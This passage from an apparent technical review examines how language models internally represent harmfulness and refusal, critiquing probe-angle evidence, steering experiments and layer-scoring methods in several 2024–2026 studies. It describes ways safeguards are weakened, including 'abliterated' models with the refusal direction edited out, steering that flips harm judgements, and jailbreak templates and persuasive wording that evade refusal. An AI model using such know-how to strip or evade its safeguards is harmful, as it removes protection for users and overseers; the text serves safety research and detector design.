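Each prompt's harm label comes from its dataset and reflects that dataset's definition of harm. Zhang and colleagues take harmful prompts from two parts of S-Eval, a safety benchmark. Their harmless prompts come from ORFuzzSet, whose prompts tend to provoke refusals, and Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual questions. Definitions of harm vary a good deal between datasets. Zhang and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that nearly half of the prompts in OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark, could count as harmful under different criteria.

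The answer label comes from the model's behaviour, so the same prompt can have different labels in different models. Zhang and colleagues run each model with random sampling turned off, then use Qwen3-Guard-Gen-8B, a language model built to classify replies, to label each direct response as an answer and each reply that declines as a refusal. Searching the replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" takes less compute but can miss refusals in unusual wording.

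Zhang and colleagues also considered using two judges, Llama Guard 3 to detect jailbreaks and OR-Judge to detect over-refusals. The judges apply different criteria, and in one example OR-Judge counted every harmless prompt as refused. The "answered" class would then contain only harmful prompts. An SVM trained to separate answered from refused prompts would partly learn to separate harmful from harmless ones, with the sign reversed, and LLM-VA would align the wrong vectors. Using one judge for all prompts makes the labels consistent, though not necessarily correct.

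### The 90-degree finding

For their preliminary analysis, Zhang and colleagues sampled 128 harmful prompts from S-Eval and 128 harmless ones from ORFuzzSet. The angle between the benign and answer vectors was close to 90 degrees across layers in all 12 models.

They acknowledged that random vectors in many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, but argued that these vectors are not random, because each separates its own two classes accurately. They suggested that the independence arises because safety training treats helpfulness and harmlessness as largely separate objectives. They also concluded that, since the vectors are perpendicular, a prompt's score along the answer vector contains no information about whether the prompt is harmful.

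Whether the models answer a prompt is not independent of whether it is harmful. When Zhang and colleagues tested the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B on benchmarks they had not used for training, it answered 0.6% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and about 83% of the harmless ones in XSTest. Any claim of independence must therefore be about the model's internal representation rather than its behaviour, and the main evidence for it is the angle between the two directions.

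### How noise affects the angle

The cosine of the angle between two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, which corresponds to 0.9 degrees. About 95% of random pairs are therefore within 1.8 degrees of a right angle. Two unrelated vectors would give an angle near 90 degrees, but so would two very noisy estimates of the same vector.

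High accuracy doesn't rule out noise. Suppose that hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, each with a within-class standard deviation of 1, and that the averages of the harmful and harmless classes are 6 units apart. A researcher computes the mean difference twice, each time from a fresh sample of 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts. Each estimate consists of the true difference, with squared length 36, plus sampling error, with squared length of about $4096\times 2/64=128$. The cosine between the two estimates is then about

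$$\frac{36}{36+128}\approx 0.22,$$

which is an angle of 77 degrees. Yet each estimate would classify about 92% of new prompts correctly. The two directions are far apart, although both estimate the same property and both work well.

Real hidden states vary much more along some axes than others, so the actual angle could be smaller or larger. It is easy to measure by splitting the prompts in half, fitting an SVM for the same label on each half, and finding the angle between the two normals, but this control is missing. A 90-degree angle between the benign and answer vectors is striking if two benign vectors from separate halves are 10 degrees apart, but much less so if they are 77 degrees apart.

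The same split would also allow a correction. Let $c_{bb}$ be the cosine between benign vectors from different halves, $c_{aa}$ the same for answer vectors, and $c_{ab}$ the cosine between a benign vector from one half and an answer vector from the other. If the errors in the two halves are unrelated, the cosine between the underlying directions is roughly

$$\frac{c_{ab}}{\sqrt{c_{aa}\,c_{bb}}}.$$

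With $c_{aa}=c_{bb}=0.22$ and $c_{ab}=0.11$, the measured angle is 84 degrees, but the estimate for the underlying directions is 60.

### How the choice of prompts affects the angle

Zhang and colleagues fit both SVMs to the same prompts, which changes what noise alone would produce. Suppose the hidden states contain no information about either label and, as is typical of random vectors in many dimensions, are all perpendicular to one another and equally long. Every prompt then gets the same weight in both SVMs. The two normals are $\sum_i b_i h_i$ and $\sum_i a_i h_i$, up to length, where $b_i$ and $a_i$ are the benign and answer labels, each $+1$ or $-1$. Their cosine is the average of $a_i b_i$. This product is $+1$ when the model behaves correctly (it answers a harmless prompt or refuses a harmful one) and $-1$ when it fails. If $f$ is the share of prompts on which the model behaves correctly,

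$$\cos\theta = 2f-1 .$$

So even in pure noise, the angle would depend on how often the model fails on the chosen prompts. It would be 0 degrees for a model that never fails, 90 for one that fails half the time, and 180 for one that always fails.

This dependence remains even when the classes really differ. Suppose harmlessness and answering each have their own direction in the hidden states, and the two directions are perpendicular and equally strong. The average harmless prompt will still differ from the average harmful one along the answering direction, because the model answers the two groups at different rates. The mean difference for each label therefore mixes the two directions. The table shows both cases, calculated from the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues report for two unmodified models on their test set.

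| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts answered | 47% | 71% |
| Harmful prompts answered | 7% | 81% |
| Prompts handled correctly | 70% | 45% |
| Angle between SVM normals if hidden states are pure noise | 66° | 96° |
| Angle between mean differences if the two true directions are perpendicular | 41° | 104° |

Two models with the same internal geometry could thus give angles of 41 and 104 degrees. When there is little noise, a hard-margin SVM can undo the mixing because its normal depends on the gap between the classes, not their averages. If Llama-3.1-8B behaved the same way on the prompts used to measure the angles, a result near 90 degrees would favour Zhang and colleagues' reading, since neither noise nor mixing would produce it.

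But the sample was not typical, because all the harmless prompts came from ORFuzzSet, a set of prompts that provoke refusals. If a model refuses them as often as it refuses the S-Eval prompts, it handles exactly half of the sample correctly, whatever the refusal rate, and both calculations give 90 degrees. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each model answered each group in this sample, so readers can't tell how much of the result comes from the choice of prompts.

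For their main experiment, they write that they selected 500 prompts per dataset on which the original models failed. Any selection for failures removes prompts on which the two labels agree, which makes the two vectors less similar. If each model had failed on every selected prompt, it would have answered all the harmful ones and refused all the harmless ones, and the two label sets would be exact opposites, as would the two vectors. The rates in the table above show that this did not happen.

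Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, ran into the same problem in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. Using XSTest, Kwon measured a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction in deep layers, and at first concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. But XSTest's harmless prompts contain alarming words that provoke refusals, so the "refusal direction" had partly captured alarming wording, and Kwon withdrew the conclusion. When Kwon varied harm and wording separately, refusal mainly followed harm.

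### Perpendicular directions can give correlated scores

Even if the two true directions were exactly perpendicular, the scores along them could still be related. For unit vectors $v_a$ and $v_b$, the covariance between the scores is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(v_a\cdot h,\; v_b\cdot h)=v_a^{\top}\Sigma\,v_b ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. It equals $v_a\cdot v_b$, up to a constant, only if the hidden states vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated.

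Take hidden states with two coordinates, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vectors are perpendicular, but the correlation between the scores is $v_a^{\top}\Sigma v_b=0.8$. If the coordinates are normally distributed around zero, the two scores have the same sign for about 80% of prompts. A model that used the first score to decide whether to answer and the second to classify safety would usually get both right. Perpendicular vectors alone therefore don't support the claim that the answer score contains no information about harm.

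*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines refusal across several languages in one multilingual model. The change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. Yet refused and answered cases differed along the harm direction by up to 0.95 standard deviations in the middle layers.

A better test of independence than the angle would be the correlation between the two scores on held-out prompts, or the AUROC of the answer vector at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues' histograms show that some harmful prompts have positive answer scores and some harmless ones have negative scores, so the two scores disagree on some prompts but could still be correlated.

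*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports different angles for the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions are closely aligned in the middle of the network, around layer 12, and diverge most in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, their cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. *HARC* used mean differences from the residual stream, whereas Zhang and colleagues used SVM normals from sublayer outputs. The directions are also defined differently. Both prompt directions in *HARC* come from the same comparison of harmful with harmless prompts, taken at different token positions, whereas the answer vector in LLM-VA is based on what the model actually did.

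### Separating harm from refusal by token position

That two-position approach comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compared the last token of the user's text with the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers. The model has seen the full request at both positions. The study used the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

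The models refused fewer of AdvBench's harmful requests without the markers that come after the user's text. Refusals fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. This suggested that the models detect harm by the end of the user's text but form much of the decision to refuse while processing the markers.

To test this idea, Zhao and colleagues needed prompts on which harm and refusal come apart. They computed the average hidden state of harmful prompts that the model refused, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and of harmless prompts that it answered, $\mu_{\text{ans}}$. They then scored the model's mistakes with

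$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{ref}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{ans}}).$$

A positive score means that a prompt the model handled wrongly resembles the refused harmful prompts more than the answered harmless ones. At the last token of the user's text, scores were mostly positive for harmful prompts that the model answered and mostly negative for harmless prompts that it refused, so the hidden states were grouped by harm. At the last token of the whole prompt, the pattern reversed and the hidden states were grouped by refusal. In Llama-2, this reversal appeared only in later layers.

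This design is more informative than the angle between the two directions because it uses the cases where the two labels disagree. If a single feature drove both judgements, the same mistakes could not fall on opposite sides at the two positions. The evidence is still correlational, and the prompts came from different sources. For example, many of the harmful prompts that the models answered came from Sorry-Bench, while the ones they refused came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench.

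Zhao and colleagues also computed the mean difference at each of the two positions, using one as a harmfulness direction and the other as a refusal direction. In Llama-2, the average cosine between them was about 0.1. They called this low because the average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.57 for held-out prompts that the model refused and −0.14 for those it answered. Those figures compare hidden states with a direction, so they are a poor benchmark for the cosine between two directions. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above the mean cosine between random vectors, so the two directions are somewhat related.

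The low cosine may also reflect which token positions the activations were read from as much as the concept. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted harm directions to four small chat models twice, once with the largest value of each coordinate over all prompt tokens and once with only the last token. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart in the same layer, even though the labels were the same. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other kind of reading, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.99. A wide angle between directions from different positions is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are separate. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to how the researcher reads the activations, which is not necessarily the feature the model uses.

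### Pushing on one and watching the other

The steering results are the more persuasive part of Zhao and colleagues' work. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 of Llama-3 made the model refuse 94% of harmless prompts, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

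Both directions can cause refusals, so refusal rates alone can't distinguish them. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues devised a "reply inversion" task. After each request, they added a question, such as whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". If the model classifies a request as harmful, the correct answer is now "Certainly", a word of agreement rather than refusal.

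Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed Qwen2's reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama-3 gave similar results. The harmfulness direction therefore affects something close to the model's judgement of harm, because a vector that only encouraged refusal would not make the model reply "Certainly".

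The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change this judgement is weaker. "No" is a refusal-like word, so the refusal direction may directly make it more likely. If the same direction also made a request seem more harmful, that would make "Certainly" more likely, and the two effects could cancel out. Zhao and colleagues also applied the two directions differently. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but had to add the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect on the earlier ones alone. They also adapted the wording of the question to each model because small models sometimes ignored it.

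The result has partly carried over to newer models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of the judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate comparison of four models, refusal depended on harm in two and on broader moral content in a third, while its basis in the fourth was unclear.

### Removing refusal and keeping recognition

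If recognising harm and refusing are separable, it should be possible to damage one and leave the other intact. Llorente-Saguer tested this by comparing base, chat and "abliterated" versions of models from four families, most with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Other people had made the abliterated versions by editing the weights to remove the refusal direction. A harm direction fitted to each model from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts had an average AUROC of 0.982, and the abliterated models scored within 0.003 of the chat models they came from.

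In a second test, Llorente-Saguer fitted a harm direction at the last token, where researchers usually find the refusal direction, projected the harm direction out of the activations, and refitted a probe. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 when the probe used that same token, but changed by at most 0.02 when it used the largest values over the whole prompt. Information about harm therefore remains elsewhere in the prompt after the last-token direction is removed. Both tests measure whether a probe can detect harm, not whether the model still uses the information.

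Experiments that disable parts of the model also suggest that recognizing harm and refusing are separate. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) describes disabling the attention heads most closely connected with refusal, then adding a vector to strengthen the model's recognition of harm. Refusal did not return, even when the vector was very large, so recognition seems to need particular components to produce a refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models could still detect and explain harm after losing the weights most involved in writing harmful content. Harmful generation and refusal could each be impaired without impairing the other.

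The ability to recognize harmful prompts also seems to develop earlier in training than the tendency to refuse them. According to *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a linear probe can already detect harmful prompts in base models, which have had no chat or safety training. The chat versions differ in that their MLP sublayers push the residual stream more strongly towards refusal, and more specifically for harmful prompts.

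### Using the harm signal as a filter

If a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it, a detector that reads the model's hidden states might catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, called Latent Guard. For each layer, it computes the average hidden state at the last token of the user's text over 100 harmful prompts, and the same average over 100 harmless ones. It scores a new prompt by taking its cosine similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the harmless one, averaged over layers, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the score is positive.

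The table compares Latent Guard's accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier. Each cell lists Latent Guard's figure first. Zhao and colleagues chose prompts that each model had handled wrongly, so the test set for both detectors differs from model to model.

| Prompts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an optimised suffix | 100% / 100% | 91% / 99% | 100% / 98% |
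| Harmful, with persuasive wording | 42% / 0% | 65% / 7% | 75% / 18% |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak template | 100% / 76% | 100% / 50% | 54% / 91% |
| Harmful, undisguised but answered | 94% / 46% | 59% / 37% | 55% / 59% |
| Harmless but refused | 100% / 84% | 79% / 50% | 92% / 50% |

The last row matters most for over-refusal. The models refused these requests, but their hidden states at the end of the user's text mostly resembled those of harmless prompts. Persuasive wording was harder to detect, and Zhao and colleagues found that it sometimes changed the harm score as well as the refusal. After they fine-tuned a model on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, it began to answer new harmful requests, but the harm scores for those requests barely changed.

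These test prompts resembled the data used to build the detector. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 22% of sexual content, compared with 92% for Llama Guard 3. Adding about 50 examples from the same category raised the Qwen2 version's rate to 94%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations, the Qwen2 and Llama-3 versions caught about a third of the unsafe messages, and Llama Guard 3 caught 47%. The Llama-2 version caught 73% but labelled only 35% of the safe messages correctly.

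Llorente-Saguer later compared the detectors on a common test set. Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.959, but with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 58% of the harmful ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 93%. A direction derived from 200 prompts does detect harm, but it covers only part of what people call harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions in Qwen2 differed between categories of risk. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning made the model classify only 32% of hateful or violent requests as harmless, compared with 100% when the direction for hateful or violent requests was subtracted.

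### Separable but not independent

The main evidence that the model represents harm and refusal separately comes from interventions. Steering can change the model's judgement of harm in a way that simply encouraging refusal would not, and the harm signal remains after edits that remove refusal. The angles between the directions add little evidence because they vary with the prompts, the token position and the amount of noise, and even directions that detect the same thing are often close to 90 degrees apart.

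The interventions are also evidence that refusal isn't fully independent of the judgement of harm, since adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse 94% of harmless requests. A better description is that recognising harm normally contributes to refusal through particular components, and that this connection sometimes fails. LLM-VA could still help in that case, since strengthening an unreliable connection may be as useful as creating a missing one. But a right angle between its two vectors can't show that the connection is missing. A direct test would be to steer along the benign and answer vectors one at a time and check whether only the benign vector changes the model's reply when it is asked whether a request is harmful.

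## Measuring separation by layer and scoring layers for intervention

Fitting an SVM at every depth produces many directions. LLM-VA fits two SVMs per sublayer, or 128 in Llama-3.1-8B, but edits only some of the sublayers. It chooses them partly by how well the SVMs separate the classes, so the choice depends on whether separation differs measurably between depths.

### SVM accuracy at every layer

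Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, measured this in models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the last token's hidden state after each layer and trained two small classifiers on it, a linear SVM with default settings and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 prompts and held out 30% of them for testing.

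Accuracy was close to chance at the token embedding, approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% within a few more layers. Base models gave about the same results as chat models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn to recognise unethical requests during pretraining, before anyone trains them to refuse.

They also ran a harder test with a third class, harmful requests disguised by jailbreak methods. The table shows the SVM's accuracy in five chat models. Layer 0 is the first transformer block.

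| Model | Embedding | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31.3% | 85.3% | 90.9% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 31.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% | 82.2% | 90.2% | 93.6% | 97.1% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 31.3% | 31.8% | 61.3% | 83.1% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
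| Falcon-7B | 31.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The Mistral row suggests that the early rise is partly due to the probe. At layer 0 the SVM was barely better than at the embedding, yet the small neural network classified 97.3% of the same prompts correctly, so the information was already there. Perhaps no flat boundary could separate the classes at that layer, or perhaps the vectors were too short for the SVM's default setting of $C = 1$. That setting regularises very strongly when activations are small, and the SVM may then give nearly every prompt the same label. Rescaling the vectors and refitting the SVM would show which explanation is right.

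### What the embedding layer can check

A token's embedding depends only on the token. In chat format, every prompt ends with the same marker, so the last token has the same embedding whether the request is harmful or not. A classifier must give identical inputs the same label, so its accuracy here is that class's share of the test set. This explains why all five models have exactly 31.3% in the first column even though their embeddings differ. The figure is slightly below one third because the class that happens to be most common in the training set is usually less common in the test set.

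The embedding is therefore a useful control. If accuracy there were well above chance, the cause would be something other than the model's processing, such as a coding mistake or a formatting difference between the classes.

Zhou and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that such weak classifiers cannot overfit hidden states. The embedding result doesn't support this, because no classifier can memorise different labels for identical points. The vectors differ at later layers, and Cover's theorem implies that a linear classifier can fit almost any labels when there are fewer prompts than dimensions.

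Their second control is a better test. They randomly labelled half of 500 harmless prompts 0 and the other half 1, then trained the same classifiers. Accuracy stayed near 50% in most cases, as expected for random labels. With the chat format, however, it averaged 66% to 67% for the Mistral models and Llama-3-8B. Zhou and colleagues suggested that a type of attention used in these models might be responsible, but no architecture can make random labels predictable in unseen prompts. The published figures suggest a simpler cause. The accuracies for these runs match fractions of 225 test prompts, while those for the other runs match fractions of 150, which implies that these runs used 750 prompts instead of 500. If the extra 250 all had the same label, a classifier that always guessed that label would be right about two thirds of the time.

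The third control weakens the main result. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from harmless prompts written by Claude. Accuracy averaged 94% to 97% across layers and was near chance only at the embedding. The two sets of prompts covered very similar topics, but Claude's were longer, at about 14 tokens compared with 10.

In the main experiment, all the harmful prompts came from benchmarks and all the harmless ones came from these two models, so a probe could score well by recognising a prompt's source. This also affects the conclusion about pretraining, because a base model's hidden states may encode a prompt's source without representing ethics.

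### When most layers score near 100%

Suppose the labels do reflect harm. Accuracy then shows roughly where the information first becomes readable, but it can't rank the layers after that point. With 150 test prompts, one error costs 0.67 percentage points. If a probe's true accuracy is 98%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98\times0.02}{150}}\approx 1.1\ \text{percentage points}.$$

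A layer that scores 99% may be no better than one that scores 97%. Testing every layer on the same prompts makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but most layers in a 32-layer model score between 97% and 99%, so which one scores highest is largely due to chance.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the classes are. A probe that puts every harmful prompt just past the boundary has the same accuracy as one that leaves a wide gap. Zhou and colleagues mapped the hidden states in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. In most chat models, harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups only after 8 or 9 layers. In base models they did not separate well at any depth, even though the SVMs were about as accurate as in chat models. A direction can classify nearly every prompt correctly and still account for little of the variation among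 them. A graded measure such as the discriminability index d′ still distinguishes layers after accuracy has levelled off.

High probe accuracy for harm is also weak evidence of where the model forms its reply. Zhou and colleagues applied the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers to see which words those states would produce. In chat models with 32 layers, words of agreement or refusal began to appear around layers 16 to 24. Base models did not show this pattern. A probe can therefore read the harm label ten or more layers before anything resembling a refusal appears, and harm accuracy alone gives a researcher no reason to prefer the earlier layers or the later ones.

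### Whether separation grows with depth

Zhang and colleagues report that the two classes separate better in deeper layers. They plotted histograms of the projections onto the benign and answer vectors for the 4th, 16th and 28th MLP sublayers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the classes overlapped less in the later sublayers. They inferred that later sublayers matter more for safety decisions.

This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' early plateau, because the two studies measured different vectors. Zhou and colleagues measured the residual stream, where information about harm normally stays through all later layers once an early layer has written it. Zhang and colleagues measured only what a single sublayer adds to the stream. A sublayer in the middle of the network may add nothing about harm even when the stream already contains plenty of information about it.

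The histograms are weak evidence of a trend, though. They come from the 256 prompts of the preliminary analysis, and Zhang and colleagues mention no held-out prompts at that stage. With so few training prompts, data piling alone could produce two tight clusters. Later sublayers also often add longer vectors. If they do here, the effective $C$ is larger in those sublayers, and the clusters could sharpen with depth even if later sublayers contained no better information about harm.

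Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, followed the separation through every layer on held-out data. They used nine chat models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and prompts from seven safety benchmarks. At each layer they standardised the last token's hidden state $h$ to get $z$, fitted a logistic regression and recorded the signed margin

$$m_\ell = w_\ell\cdot z_\ell + b_\ell ,$$

which is positive on the safe side of the boundary and negative on the unsafe side. Each prompt therefore has a profile of margins, one per layer. Standardising removes most of the problem with activation size.

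In Llama-3.1-8B, the average profiles of safe and unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, one of the benchmarks, separated in the early layers and stayed apart. To find out which part of a profile is informative, Sim and Park summarised it in three ways: the level of the margins, the movement towards the unsafe side between neighbouring layers, and the overall shape, such as where the profile first crosses the boundary. They did this for the logistic margin and for two other scores, based on distances to the class averages and to the nearest training prompts. A classifier that used only the levels had an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.900 for movement alone, 0.851 for shape alone and 0.955 for all three together.

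The persistence comes partly from the architecture, since each layer's state is the previous state plus an addition. The additions can still be informative. Sim and Park trained a small recurrent network on the differences between successive hidden states, and it reached 0.945, slightly better than the best single layer. However, the network could combine the additions from all depths, while LLM-VA fits a separate SVM to each one.

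Probing the best layer instead of the final one helped only slightly. A probe on the final layer had an average AUROC of 0.933, and a probe on the layer that did best on validation data had 0.941. In Llama-3.1-8B, both scored 0.947. The full method, which combines all layers, helped more, especially when few false alarms were allowed. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe prompts, it caught 75.0% of unsafe prompts, compared with 68.6% for the best single layer.

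The advantage of a well-chosen layer also depends on the test data resembling the training data. When Sim and Park left one benchmark out of training, the best single-layer probe averaged only 0.842 on the omitted benchmark. A classifier that combined mean-difference scores from all layers averaged 0.889, although it had done worse than the single-layer probe on familiar benchmarks. The late-layer logistic boundaries separated the training benchmarks about 2.6 times as widely as the mean differences did, but they kept only 43% of that separation on new benchmarks, while the mean differences kept all of theirs. A layer's high validation score may therefore reflect a close fit to the training benchmarks, as may any layer score that uses validation accuracy.

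### The layer score in LLM-VA

Zhang and colleagues don't rank sublayers by accuracy alone. They want sublayers that are both accurate and influential, and they measure influence by comparing each sublayer's vectors with those from the final residual stream. For each sublayer,

$$\text{Score}=C_a\,\text{Acc}_a+C_b\,\text{Acc}_b,\qquad C_a=v_a^{\text{fin}}\cdot v_a,\quad C_b=v_b^{\text{fin}}\cdot v_b .$$

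Here $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the sublayer's answer and benign vectors, $v_a^{\text{fin}}$ and $v_b^{\text{fin}}$ are the corresponding vectors from the final residual stream, and $\text{Acc}_a$ and $\text{Acc}_b$ are the SVMs' accuracies on validation prompts. All the vectors have unit length, so $C_a$ and $C_b$ are cosines. The reasoning is that a change along a direction that matches the final one will carry through to the model's decision. Multiplying cosine by accuracy is meant to exclude sublayers that do well on only one of the two.

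The table applies the formula to three invented sublayers. The last column replaces each accuracy with $2\,\text{Acc}-1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Sublayer | $C_a$, $C_b$ | $\text{Acc}_a$, $\text{Acc}_b$ | Score | Score with chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.90, 0.95 | 1.015 | 0.930 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.99 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
| C | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.700 | 0 |

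Sublayer B separates the classes best but ranks last. Sublayer C scores more than three times as high as B, even though its probe does no better than chance. Useful accuracies lie between 0.5 and 1, so they can change a term by at most a factor of two. Cosines can lie anywhere from about 0 to 1, so they can change it much more. Zhou and colleagues' results for the residual stream suggest that most sublayers could have accuracies above 0.9, in which case the ranking would depend almost entirely on cosine.

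Sublayer C is an extreme case, since an SVM that can't separate the classes would be unlikely to produce a normal so close to the final one. But failing to subtract chance accuracy also causes a more ordinary problem for the answer vector, whose classes are often unequal. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 73% of Zhang and colleagues' test prompts. If it refused a similar share of the validation prompts, a classifier that always predicted refusal would have an accuracy of about 0.73. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two classes, would correct for this.

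Adding the two terms can also favour a sublayer that does well on only one label. A sublayer with $C_b=0.8$, $\text{Acc}_b=0.95$ and $C_a=0$ scores 0.76, while one with both cosines at 0.35 and both accuracies at 0.95 scores 0.665. The first ranks higher even though its answer vector is orthogonal to the final one and the weight edit needs both vectors. Multiplying the two terms, or ranking by the smaller one, would favour sublayers that do reasonably well on both labels.

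Negative cosines lower the score. A sublayer might consistently push against the final direction, for example by making refusal less likely when the rest of the network makes it more likely. Editing such a sublayer could have a large effect, but the formula would rank it at the bottom.

### Why late sublayers tend to score higher

Zhang and colleagues found that later sublayers generally had higher scores, and that attention and MLP sublayers had similar score distributions. They took the higher scores as a sign that later sublayers are more relevant to safety, but the scoring formula may produce the same pattern by itself.

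To see why, let $o_i^{(k)}$ be the output of sublayer $k$ for prompt $i$. Ignoring the final rescaling, the last hidden state is the embedding plus the sum of these outputs. Suppose the classes are the same size, every prompt ends with the same token, and regularisation is strong enough for each SVM normal to follow the mean difference. The embedding then cancels out. Sublayer $k$'s vector points along

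$$u_k=\sum_i y_i\,o_i^{(k)},$$

and the final vector points along the sum of all the $u_k$. If the $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, the cosine for sublayer $k$ is

$$C^{(k)}=\frac{\|u_k\|}{\sqrt{\sum_j\|u_j\|^2}} .$$

The squared cosines add up to 1, so each one measures how much of the final difference between the classes its sublayer wrote directly. With 64 sublayers that contribute equally, each cosine is 0.125. If the last eight contribute vectors four times as long as the others do, their cosines rise to 0.29 and the rest fall to 0.07. Longer outputs are enough to cause this, even when they separate the classes no better relative to their own spread. It would also happen with random labels, because each $u_k$ would then be noise whose length grows with the length of the outputs.

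The formula is only a guide, because real sublayers write in overlapping directions and SVM normals don't always follow the mean difference. Dividing each sublayer's outputs by their typical length wouldn't remove the effect, because the final stream still contains the original lengths. A simple control would be to shuffle the labels, refit all the SVMs and compute the scores again. If the scores still rose towards the late sublayers, that rise would come from the method.

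A high cosine reflects a sublayer's direct contribution to the final state, so an edit there probably does reach the output. A low cosine is harder to interpret, because an early sublayer can influence the answer by writing a signal that later sublayers read and transform. That signal may be essential even if it is perpendicular to the final vector. If models recognise harm early and convert that recognition into refusal later, as several of the interventions described earlier suggest, a comparison with the final state is most likely to miss the sublayers that first recognise harm.

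### How many sublayers the score excludes

In practice, the score keeps most sublayers, so these weaknesses matter less than they would if it selected only a few. The table gives the numbers for four of Zhang and colleagues' twelve models.

| Model | Layers | Sublayers | Sublayers kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 64 | 42 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 72 | 60 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 56 | 36 | 64% |
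| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 96 | 54 | 56% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the 42 selected sublayers span at least 21 of the 32 layers, and at least 10 layers have both sublayers edited. The method recomputes scores in every round, so the selected set can change during editing. The score works more as a filter that removes the lowest-ranked third of sublayers than as a search for the layers responsible for safety.

Each model has its own setting for the number to keep. For all 12 models it is a multiple of six between 30 and 60, the range that Zhang and colleagues explored. Three models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B, use the maximum of 60, so their best value may be higher.

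As the number of edited sublayers increased from 30 to 60, F1 for most models rose to a peak and then fell. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed stable up to a point and then dropped sharply, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to edits reaching the early layers. This is good evidence that editing early layers harms performance, but weaker evidence that the score helps in choosing layers, because the experiment varied only how far down the ranking the edits went. Choosing the last 42 sublayers without computing any score might have worked as well.

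### Choosing the layer with the best separation

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, use a more direct criterion. Their aim is to detect unsafe prompts without changing the model, so they need only one layer. The procedure has four steps:

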